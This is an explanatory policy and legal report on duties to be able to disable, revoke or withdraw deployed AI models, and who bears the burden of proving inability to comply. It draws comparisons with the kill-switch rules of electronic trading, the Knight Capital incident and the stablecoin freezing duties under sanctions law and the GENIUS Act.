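# Obligations to ensure that deployed AI systems can be disabled, revoked or withdrawn

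## What it means to disable, revoke or withdraw a deployed model

An AI model is deployed once its developer makes it available to people outside the company, whether in a chat application, inside another firm's product or as a file that anyone may download. Lawmakers have asked whether the developer must be able to stop a deployed model that turns out to be dangerous, cut off some or all of its users or take it off the market, and who must prove what if the developer says it cannot. The idea is older than the AI debate. Rules for electronic trading and digital assets already require some firms to be able to block orders or freeze holdings. Most of the texts on AI are proposals, so it matters whether a given text is a law, a bill, a recommendation or a voluntary commitment.

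### Weights, inference and access

An AI model is stored as a collection of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. A large model has many billions of them. The weights do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable chips and runs inference, the calculation that turns a request into a reply. An AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps such as browsing websites or writing code, depends on inference at every step.

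Running a model requires chips, electricity and usually a network connection, so whoever controls these can interrupt it. But the weights can be copied like any other file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model whether or not the developer approves.

Whether a developer can disable or withdraw a model depends largely on where the copies are. A hosted model's weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud partner. Users send requests through an application or a programming interface (API) and receive only the answers. With an open-weight model, anyone may download and run the weights. Licensing falls between the two. The developer allows another company to run or resell the model, and what the developer can still switch off depends on the contract and the technical arrangements.

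A hosted model can be simple to stop. Cutting the power to its servers or severing their network connection may be enough. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, considers a local cut-off technically trivial, since an operator can just unplug a cable (quoted in Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Scientific American, September 2026). The other containment tools he described depend on the defenders knowing where the system is running. That is easy for a developer that keeps every copy on its own servers, but locating the copies may be the whole difficulty once other people hold the weights.

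### Disabling, revoking, withdrawing and recalling

Disabling a model means stopping it, or one of its functions, from running. If a developer learns that criminals are using its model's browsing tool to break into websites, it can switch off browsing for everyone and let the model keep answering ordinary questions, or stop the model altogether.

Revoking a model means ending access to it for particular users, accounts or customers. In the same example, the developer cancels the credentials of the customer behind the break-ins, and everyone else can still use the model.

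Withdrawing a model means ceasing to offer it to new or existing users. A developer has begun to withdraw an old model when it closes the model to new customers and gives existing customers six months to move to another, even though the model keeps running during that time. EU law uses the word more narrowly, to mean keeping a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, as when an importer holds back a shipment of AI-equipped scanners that no hospital has yet received.

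Recall, again as EU law defines it, applies to the scanners that hospitals already have. The provider gets them back, takes them out of service or disables them. With pure software, returning a copy achieves little because the user may have kept another, so an effective recall will usually depend on taking the system out of service or disabling it.

The developer of an open-weight model can quickly withdraw it by taking down the download page, but this neither revokes anyone's ability to run the model nor disables the copies users already hold. A law that required "withdrawal" would therefore achieve much less than its drafters expected if they meant "disabling".

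Each of these measures can be broad or narrow. A selective shutdown cuts off some users, places or functions while the rest continue. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, contrasts disconnecting one chip with disconnecting a data centre, and notes that broader measures may cause more disruption to people who had no part in the incident.

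### Three duties inside the phrase "kill switch"

In public debate, most of this goes by the name "kill switch". Feldgoise and colleagues use the term for a system that lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to an ongoing harmful event. They point to industrial safety, where such systems halt refineries and chemical plants under hazardous conditions. But Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley told Hall that a factory has one big switch for all the machines, whereas for AI the switch is "more of an aspiration than a reality". Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, prefers to speak of an ecosystem of actions that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and he thinks these actions are useless to a company that has not settled its policies in advance.

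The phrase is also legally ambiguous. People use it for the means of stopping a model, for an official's power to demand a stop, and sometimes for the evidence that stopping works. A legislature can impose a duty covering any one of these without the others.

A duty to have a shutdown capability requires the technical and organisational means to disable, revoke or withdraw a model when needed. The organisational means, which are easy to overlook, include someone on call at night with the authority to act and a working line to the cloud provider. SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful models to implement shutdown capabilities (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). If a legislature enacted only a clause of that kind, the company alone would decide when to use the capability. Vermeer's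 main doubt, as Hall reports it, is about this arrangement. A firm has reasons not to use a switch, even one that is trivial to build, because shutting down a system disrupts its operations and weakens its competitive position.

A capability condition is a rule that allows a provider to offer a product only if the provider can already block or stop it, so the provider may not lawfully release a model until those means exist. Under an ordinary capability duty, an authority may discover after release that the means are missing and impose a penalty while people are using the model.

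The duty to obey a shutdown order is separate from the duty to build a shutdown capability. A shutdown order is a public authority's binding instruction to use that capability. Courts give comparable orders without requiring anyone to prepare for them. For example, a judge who finds that a shop sells counterfeit bags can order it to stop, which the shop can do without any special machinery. A developer may need a good deal of machinery to stop a model, and if no law required it to build any, the authority may learn only in an emergency that the machinery is missing.

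An order also has to reach the right party. Feldgoise and colleagues list the questions an official would have to answer before issuing one: where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to verify the result. The party in control may be a cloud or network company rather than the developer, because a model can be stopped at several layers.

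Verification can require a developer to provide proof at two points. Before any emergency, the developer may have to show that its shutdown capability exists, through documents, an inspection or a drill. After an order, it may have to show that it complied, perhaps with server records that let an inspector confirm that inference stopped. Neither kind of evidence is a good substitute for the other. For example, a successful drill in March is weak evidence that a shutdown in November reached every copy of the model.

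A law can require developers to provide evidence about whether they can shut down a model without requiring them to have that ability. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amending SB 53, the narrower successor to SB 1047, to make developers disclose whether they retained the ability to shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The committee said that this was only a disclosure requirement and that, unlike SB 1047, the bill did not oblige anyone to maintain the ability. A developer with no means of stopping its model could have complied by saying so. Disclosure is weak proof because it can be a bare statement. The recommendations California published in November 2026 would go further by requiring developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts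 an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### What a developer may mean by "we cannot"

A developer claims technical inability when it says it cannot carry out a shutdown order with the means it has. It may make this claim in four different situations.

It may be impossible for anyone to disable every copy of a model. If thieves copy a model's weights and spread them over private machines in several countries, the developer can stop its own servers, but neither it nor any government can find all the other copies. Vermeer told Hall that containing or disrupting a system on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do". California's November report, as summarised in Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language news article, also acknowledges that it is difficult to disable models already deployed on independent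 outside servers. This is a weaker claim than Vermeer's, and the difference matters in practice because an authority that cannot reach every laptop may still reach the large commercial hosts on which most people run their copies.

Self-created inability results from the developer's own earlier choice of design or release. Suppose a company licensed its model to a carmaker to run inside vehicles and never built a remote shut-off. It cannot stop the model today, but it could have kept that power when it signed the contract. Publishing open weights is another example. Once many people have downloaded the files, perhaps no one can disable every copy, as with the theft, but here the developer chose to publish. A rule based only on what the developer can do now would treat the two cases alike, while one based on how the inability arose could excuse the victim of the theft and hold the publisher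 responsible. Even the inability caused by the theft may be partly self-created if investigators find that the company guarded its weights carelessly.

A developer that says it cannot comply sometimes means that it could, but only with serious harm or loss. Hospitals may rely on the model to schedule operations, and stopping it suddenly would do harm. The developer would also lose revenue and perhaps customers. The disagreement is then over how much harm or loss the law expects people to bear, and whose harm or loss counts. Delaying operations is a better reason to hesitate than losing subscriptions.

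Finally, the developer may be able to stop the model only for everyone at once. For example, an authority might order it to cut off users in one region when its systems cannot distinguish them from other users. Whether this counts as inability depends on the wording of the order, since a total shutdown would cut off those users but go far beyond what the authority asked for. The problem would be acute under the Californian recommendations, which call for the least restrictive measures sufficient to remove the threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. If only a total shutdown would work, the authority would have to decide whether the threat justifies it. Here too, the developer may have caused the problem, for instance by never building controls for separate customers or regions.

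### Who has to prove it

The developer holds most of the facts that would settle such a claim, including how its servers are arranged, what its licences allow and who has copies of the model. It therefore matters who must prove them, and the law divides that task into two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to put forward evidence on a point before the other side has to answer it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party bearing it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

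The burden of production and the burden of persuasion can fall on different parties. Suppose a customer leaves a coat at a dry cleaner's, the cleaner fails to return it, and she sues. She can show that she handed the coat over and never got it back, but she has no way of knowing what happened to it in the shop. In many American courts the cleaner then has the burden of production, so it must offer some evidence of its own, such as a police report of a burglary, or lose on that point. Suppose it produces the report, the customer answers that the staff had left the door unlocked, and the judge finds the two accounts equally likely. The party with the burden of persuasion then loses, and in many of the same courts that is the customer.

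If an authority orders a developer to stop a model, the developer may claim that it is technically unable to comply. If the developer bears the burden of production, it must support that claim with evidence such as system diagrams, licence contracts or the record of a failed attempt. If it also bears the burden of persuasion and the evidence is evenly balanced, its claim fails and it is in breach of the order. If the authority bore the burden of persuasion, the developer would not be in breach on the same evidence. A statute can place the two burdens on different parties. If it mentions neither, the general rules of the court or agency determine who bears them.

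### The position in December 2026

Few of these duties are in force. The EU's AI Act, which is law but applies in stages, includes powers to require withdrawal and recall. California's SB 53 has been law since September 2025. AGORA's database entry on it, *California SB 53 September 2025*, lists safety frameworks, risk assessments, transparency reports and incident reporting, but no duty to keep a shutdown capability. The state's November recommendations would go much further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out verified protocols for companies to shut down their models and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. But as UA.News points out, the recommendations bind no one until the legislature acts, and California currently has no such emergency power. Legislators can introduce bills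 from 7 December, according to CalMatters. In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a shutdown capability and create a power to order shutdowns. It was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September is voluntary and mainly covers internal and external safety auditing, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and AP expects them to have difficulty passing AI rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster.

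## Shut-off duties in electronic trading from 2010

Securities regulators had to deal with fast automated systems that go wrong well before legislators took up AI. By 2010, computer programs known as trading algorithms sent a large share of the orders on American stock exchanges, and a faulty one could do great damage before anyone noticed. The United States, and later the European Union, adopted legally binding rules that require firms to be able to block or cancel such orders.

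### The US Market Access Rule

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange. Everyone else trades through a broker, and each order carries the broker's identification code. A customer's order usually passes through the broker's computers on its way to the exchange. But by 2010, some brokers were letting hedge funds and other fast traders use their codes to send orders straight to the exchange, which saved time and helped keep trading strategies private. The industry called this "naked" access if nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange.

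The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, feared that a broker in this position might not know what its customers were trading under its code and would have no way to stop them. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that introduced the new rule, gives the example of an algorithm that places 1,000 orders a second and malfunctions, repeating an order for 300 shares at $20 each. If two minutes pass before anyone notices, the algorithm will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million to the market.

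The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. A broker with access to an exchange must have controls "reasonably designed" to block three kinds of orders before they reach the exchange: those that would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, those that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition, and those that the customer may not lawfully place. The broker must also restrict its trading systems to people it has approved. The "reasonably designed" standard leaves the details to each broker, and a control can meet it and still fail on occasion.

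The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these safeguards. It may buy the software from an outside company and run it on that company's premises, but the broker must be able to monitor it in real time, and only the broker may decide to change the settings. The supplier must be independent of the customer, because the SEC did not want customers to police themselves. Some commenters objected that customers' own technology could be just as good, and one warned that the delay from a separate system could destroy the business model of certain options traders. The SEC replied that responsibility belongs with the firm through which orders reach the market.

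It did allow one exception, under which a broker may assign certain legal checks, by written contract, to another registered broker that knows the final customer better. The first broker must be able to show why the other is better placed, must keep reviewing the other's work and cannot rely only on its assurance that the controls exist. The first broker also remains responsible for the result.

At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Some commenters asked the SEC to let a chief risk officer, a compliance officer or an outside firm certify instead, but the SEC refused because it wanted the most senior managers to answer for the controls. *Market Access Rule*, by the industry's self-regulatory body FINRA, describes periodic testing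 as the basis for the certification.

The rule lets a broker give customers access only if it can already block their orders, which made "naked" access, without such controls, unlawful. But it does not require an official to approve the controls before trading starts. The broker assesses them itself, and the regulator may not learn that the assessment was wrong until after an accident.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

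Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had such an accident a year after the rule took effect. The following account comes from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted in a settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used an automated router called SMARS, which split customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained code for a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop sending orders on its own.

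In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders that would start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a software switch, that had once turned Power Peg on. From 27 July staff installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

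At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff automated emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", and 97 arrived before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag started Power Peg, and the server kept sending orders to the market for customer requests it had already filled.

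Senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any control that would block orders. Knight's main risk monitor raised no automatic alarm, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team searched for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and incoming orders then triggered Power Peg on those servers too.

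Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally built up a holding of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and a short position of about $3.15 billion in others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

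The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, no firm-wide capital limit tied to an automatic block and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. It also found that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, but they had been given none. The findings do not indicate that Knight was physically unable to disconnect. It owned the servers, and presumably someone could have pulled a cable, as Vermeer suggests for AI. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies, but the router did not have one.

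Knight's annual review and certification of its controls were also deficient. Its staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule required a statement that the controls did comply. The SEC found the certificate defective, though it accepted that the wording was a drafting error and that the chief executive believed the controls were sound. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates in the same belief. Better wording would probably not have prevented the accident. Having to sign personally gives a senior manager a reason to ask questions, but the certificate is still unreliable if the review it relies on is inadequate.

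Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to examine its software releases, routers, capital limits and incident procedures. The consultant then had to certify in writing that the revised controls were reasonably designed. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the trading loss. The risk of such a loss gave Knight a much stronger commercial reason than the fine to build a reliable way of stopping its router, but it had not built one.

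### The EU's kill functionality

EU law explicitly requires a means of emergency cancellation. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Its Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, meaning those that have not yet led to a trade, on any or all of the trading venues to which it is connected. The duty covers orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. It has applied since January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*.

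The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for every order it sends, which makes a selective shutdown possible. For example, if one client's algorithm malfunctions on exchanges in Paris and Frankfurt, the firm can find and cancel that client's orders on both exchanges while its other clients continue trading.

Article 12 does not define "immediately" in seconds. It also does not require a single shut-off button, according to *Kill functionality* (2017), a published answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority. A firm with several trading systems may combine switches and procedures, provided that a single decision can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all its orders or any subset of them.

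Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so a kill function could not have reversed Knight's 4 million trades. It also does not prevent a faulty algorithm from sending new orders. Under other articles of the regulation, firms must cap the number of times an algorithm can repeat a strategy, and the trading system must switch off automatically at the cap and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Such a cap might have ended Knight's 45 minutes of trading much sooner. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Because an abrupt stop can also cause harm, firms must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading and must have a plan for managing the remaining orders and positions.

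A firm that lets clients trade under its code must be able to stop their orders and suspend or withdraw their access. As in the United States, only the firm may set the limits on clients' orders, and every order must pass through them. The European Commission's rules also require that compliance staff can always contact the people who can use the kill function. The firm must periodically test its emergency contact arrangements, including those for nights and weekends. Supervisors and trading venues must always be able to reach the staff who monitor trading.

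### Testing, and the exchange's own switch

Before using an order-sending algorithm, a firm must test it in an environment separate from the live market, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the launch. Each year the firm assesses its systems and writes a validation report. Its internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies. The assessment includes a stress test of the trading systems and the kill function at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Testing the kill function under this load matters because a firm is most likely to need it when its systems are overloaded.

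Exchanges and other trading venues have matching duties under EU Delegated Regulation 2017/584. They must require members to certify that they have tested their algorithms to avoid causing disorderly trading, and to explain how they tested them. Venues must also assess their members' compliance every year. They must be able to suspend a member's access, including at the request of a public authority, and must operate a kill function. A venue can use this function to cancel a member's orders after a suspension, when erroneous duplicates appear in the order book, or when the member requests it because it is "technically unable" to delete the orders itself.

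EU law gives the exchange the means to cancel a member's orders when the member is technically unable to do so. The member still has its own duty under Article 12, so a firm that never built a kill function could not use the exchange's as an excuse.

The main recent development in Europe is ESMA's guidance, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), published in February. It draws on a joint exercise in 2024 in which national supervisors examined firms' pre-trade controls. That exercise followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. The briefing covers governance, testing and outsourcing, and ESMA (2026) said on its release that it also touches on the growing use of AI in trading. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* points out that the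 briefing is not binding, though the law firm advises treating it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

The Market Access Rule still applies in the United States. The SEC estimates that about 500 brokers each spend about 160 hours a year on compliance, and about $20,500 on outside hardware and software, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*.

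### How far the comparison with AI holds

The American and European rules impose much the same requirements. Before it starts trading, a firm must have the means to block orders, and it must control those means itself. It must also check regularly that they work, and a designated senior person or body must answer for the result. Issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency, later came under comparable duties to be able to freeze holdings. If legislators applied the trading requirements to AI, a developer would have to gather evidence of its shutdown capability long before any authority ordered it to stop a model.

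The test suits a hosted model fairly well, because the developer can block a user's account much as a broker blocks a customer's orders. Deciding when to block is harder. Trading software can compare an order with a number, such as a price or a capital limit, but no comparable number separates a dangerous request to an AI model from a harmless one. An AI developer would therefore depend even more than Knight did on staff who know when to stop the system.

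The comparison with electronic trading fails once other people hold a model's weights. An order to buy shares on an exchange has no effect until the exchange accepts it, and exchanges admit only members whom they can identify and suspend. If the broker cannot cancel an order, the exchange may be able to. A downloaded model can run without anyone's approval, so if its developer cannot disable it, there may be no other party able to intervene.

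The SEC faced a milder version of this problem with naked access, where orders bypassed the broker's systems, and solved it by banning the arrangement. Brokers could not excuse themselves by saying they had no control over orders they never handled. The equivalent rule for AI would forbid developers to publish weights at all, or to license them without a remote shut-off. That would be much more restrictive, because traders who lost naked access gave up some speed but could still trade through a broker's filters, whereas a ban on open weights would take away the freedom to run and modify a model independently, which is much of the reason for publishing weights.

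## Freezing duties for digital assets, 2018 to 2026

Some makers of digital assets can claim more credibly than the brokers who allowed naked access that they lack control, because they wrote software that runs on other people's computers and then gave up the power to change or stop it. US law has dealt with such claims in two ways. Sanctions law requires people to freeze property in which a listed person has an interest, which works only if somebody controls the property. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 forbids companies to issue certain digital tokens unless they can freeze them.

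### The duty to block property

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, administers economic sanctions. Much of its power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the President declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. OFAC keeps a list of sanctioned people and organisations. An American who holds property belonging to one of them must block it, meaning the owner still owns it but can no longer move, sell or spend it.

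Civil liability under these rules is strict. If a bank sends $50,000 to a listed arms dealer who opened his account under a false name, OFAC can fine the bank even though it did not know who he was. The maximum fine is a fixed sum adjusted for inflation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A criminal conviction requires proof that the violation was wilful. Strict liability does not make anyone responsible for blocking property they never held.

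In March 2018 OFAC announced that the same duties apply to virtual currency, and in November it put Bitcoin addresses on its list for the first time. An address works like an account number, and whoever has the matching private key, a kind of password, can spend the coins at that address. A company that keeps its customers' keys can block their coins much as a bank blocks an account. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program*, a rule that FinCEN and OFAC (2026) proposed in April, states that between January 2015 and November 2025 OFAC received about 5,800 reports of blocked property and 3,000 of rejected transactions that named a particular stablecoin. But many people keep their own keys, so there is no custodian that could block their coins.

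Sanctions law traditionally punished companies that let a listed person's money through, but it did not expressly require them to prepare to stop it. OFAC published advice on compliance programmes, including a 2021 guide for the virtual currency industry. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, the April proposal is the first explicit requirement that any category of Americans maintain an effective sanctions compliance programme.

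### Tornado Cash and the code nobody controls

Most virtual currencies run on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Anyone can read the record and follow coins from one address to another. Tornado Cash is open-source software that obscures where digital assets come from and where they go, according to a court description quoted in *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (Hardy, Danch and Lenahan-Pfahlert, 2024). A user paid coins into a shared pool and later withdrew the same amount to a new address, so an observer could not easily match the payment to the withdrawal.

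The pools were smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them an instruction. A developer can write a smart contract so that the holder of a special key can change or halt it. If nobody has that power, the contract is immutable. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the people behind Tornado Cash permanently removed anyone's ability to control the code that did the mixing. After that, they could not have stopped the pools.

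OFAC added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder stolen funds. The listing barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash and covered its website address and associated wallet addresses, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024). Six users sued, arguing that IEEPA lets OFAC block only "property" and that immutable smart contracts are not property. They lost in the district court and appealed.

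On 26 November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for the plaintiffs in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, holding that immutable smart contracts are not property under the relevant sanctions laws (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). The district court had deferred to OFAC's broad definition of property. But earlier that year, in *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court had ended deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes, so the appeal judges interpreted the word themselves. They held that property, in its ordinary meaning, is something a person can own (Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code*). An owner can control a thing and keep others from using it, and nobody could do either with these contracts. OFAC had also argued that the code counted as a contract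 or a service, both of which its regulations treat as property. The court rejected this argument because a contract needs at least two parties, and the code was a tool that people used rather than a service.

Because the court found that OFAC had no power to block the code, it did not have to decide whether someone who receives a valid order can avoid it by showing that compliance is impossible. OFAC had not ordered the developers to stop the pools, and the developers were not asking a court to excuse them. The plaintiffs were users who wanted to keep using the software. The court also did not decide whether the developers had done anything wrong by giving up control. The developers had created their own inability to stop the pools, but the court's reading of "property" did not depend on how that inability arose.

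The law firm BCLP thinks the ruling may be narrow. Many networks that describe themselves as decentralised belong to a DAO, a group that governs software through its members' votes. A DAO often keeps some control over the service, and BCLP thinks the ruling's reasoning would not apply in that case. If that is right, the ruling gives developers an incentive to give up control completely, because OFAC can still sanction software that someone can stop.

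Giving up control of a service does not necessarily protect its developers from prosecution. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list in March 2025, presenting this as an exercise of its discretion, but the prosecution of co-founder Roman Storm continued. Prosecutors had charged him in 2023 with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him on the licensing charge but could not agree on the other two, so the trial did not settle whether he had violated sanctions by helping to build and run a service whose core he could not switch off. The following month he asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

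### How an issuer freezes a token

Stablecoins usually have a company, the issuer, in charge. A customer pays the issuer a dollar for a token, and the issuer promises to buy it back for a dollar. The tokens are entries in a smart contract, which records how many each address holds. The issuer does not have the holders' private keys, so it cannot use their accounts to take their tokens. But it wrote the contract, and it can include commands that only it may use.

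In a typical design, the contract checks every transfer against a blocklist. Suppose address A holds 500 tokens and its owner tries to send 200 to address B. The contract checks that the owner signed the instruction, that A holds at least 200 tokens and that A is not on the blocklist. If all three checks pass, it deducts 200 from A and adds 200 to B.

To freeze A, the issuer sends the contract a command, signed with its own key, that adds A to the blocklist. The contract then rejects any attempt by A's owner to move tokens. The record still shows 500 tokens at A, and every other address works as before. The issuer needs no help from A's owner or from an exchange, and it can lift the freeze by taking A off the list.

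A court may want tokens returned, not just frozen. Some issuers can "burn" tokens, which permanently removes them from circulation, and then issue the same number to another address. In the example, A's balance falls from 500 to zero, a government-controlled wallet receives 500 new tokens, and the total in circulation stays the same. FinCEN and OFAC report that federal courts order this fairly regularly, and that issuers have used it to return money to victims of crime.

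A large case began in June 2025, when the Justice Department asked a court in Washington to order the forfeiture of 225,364,961 USDT, a stablecoin worth about a dollar per token. The department alleged that the addresses holding the tokens belonged to a network that had laundered the proceeds of investment fraud through hundreds of thousands of transactions. Tether, which issues USDT, had announced in November 2023 that it had frozen about $225 million of its tokens during an investigation with the department. The freeze mattered because a forfeiture case takes months or years, whereas the owner of an unfrozen address can empty it in minutes. In February 2026, federal prosecutors in North Carolina announced the seizure of another $61 million in cryptocurrency.

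A freeze applies to an address, not a person. If the owner moves the tokens before the issuer acts, or exchanges them for a currency that nobody can freeze, the issuer blocks an empty address. An address may also belong to an exchange that pools the tokens of thousands of customers, so freezing it would lock out all of them. Issuers can freeze tokens only if they designed the token's contract to allow it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, noted in a March 2026 proposal that only "certain" issuers have this capability.

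### The GENIUS Act's capability condition

The U.S. Congress's *GENIUS Act* (2025), signed on 18 July 2025, makes the ability to freeze tokens compulsory for payment stablecoins, which are tokens used for payment that the issuer must redeem for a fixed amount of money. Only a permitted issuer may issue one in the United States. It can be a subsidiary of an insured bank or credit union, or a company with federal or state approval. Anyone else who knowingly issues one risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation and five years in prison. Most of the Act is not yet in force. It takes effect 18 months after signature or 120 days after the federal regulators issue final rules, whichever comes sooner. The OCC issued the first major final rule in late October 2026, so the earlier date is 18 January 2027.

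Section 4 allows a company to issue payment stablecoins only if it has the "technological capability" to carry out any lawful order and does carry it out. A company fails this test if its contract has no blocklist, even if it is willing to obey, or if it has a blocklist and refuses to use it. The clause has no exception for an issuer that finds compliance impossible. An issuer that said it could not freeze an address would be admitting that it should never have issued the token.

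The Act defines "lawful order" fairly narrowly. The order must be final and valid under federal law, and it must come from a court with jurisdiction or a federal agency acting within its statutory powers. It must require the recipient to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of stablecoins that the recipient issued, and it must identify the stablecoins or accounts with "reasonable particularity". A list of twelve addresses would presumably satisfy this, while an instruction to freeze everything that belongs to drug traffickers would not, because the issuer would have to work out who the traffickers are. The order must also be open to judicial or administrative review or appeal, though the definition does not require the review to take place before the freeze.

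These limits protect holders and make the condition workable for issuers. Before launching a token, a company can find out what an order may require and build a contract that can do it. In this respect the Act resembles the EU's kill functionality requirement for trading algorithms, which also obliges firms to be able to carry out a known operation.

Section 4 imposes a separate, broader duty on issuers to have the technical capabilities, policies and procedures to block, freeze and reject transactions that violate federal or state law. This duty applies without a lawful order and covers state law, which the definition of a lawful order leaves out. According to Mondaq's *The GENIUS Act And Financial Crimes Compliance*, the duty also covers tokens whose holders have no relationship with the issuer, including people who keep their own keys.

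Before the Treasury blocks a foreign person's property, it must try to coordinate with the stablecoin issuer so that the issuer can block that person's stablecoins effectively. But it does not have to warn the issuer of a particular action, presumably because a leak would give the target time to move the money.

The Act requires an issuer to keep control of its own token, but the token can run on a network that nobody controls. A regulator may not refuse an application because the issuer plans to use an open or decentralised network. The Act also excludes people who develop blockchain protocols, or validate transactions on them, from its definition of a digital asset service provider, a category that includes exchanges.

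### Who checks that the issuer can do it

A federal regulator reviews the application before the company issues anything, which the SEC's Market Access Rule does not require for brokers. But the review may not reveal much about the technology. The regulator must assess whether the applicant can meet the requirements of section 4, based on the applicant's "financial condition and resources". It may refuse only if it determines that the applicant's activities would be unsafe or unsound, and it must explain a refusal in writing. If it does not decide within 120 days of receiving a substantially complete application, the application is deemed approved under the Act. An issuer could therefore be approved with an untested freezing function.

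The issuer must submit its first certificate within 180 days of approval and a new one every year. The certificate states that the issuer has programmes "reasonably designed" to prevent it from facilitating money laundering and terrorist financing, including one for complying with sanctions. It does not have to state that the issuer can freeze a token. A regulator may revoke the approval of an issuer that fails to certify, and knowingly submitting a false certificate is a crime. But people can sign in good faith on the basis of an inadequate review, as they did at Knight Capital.

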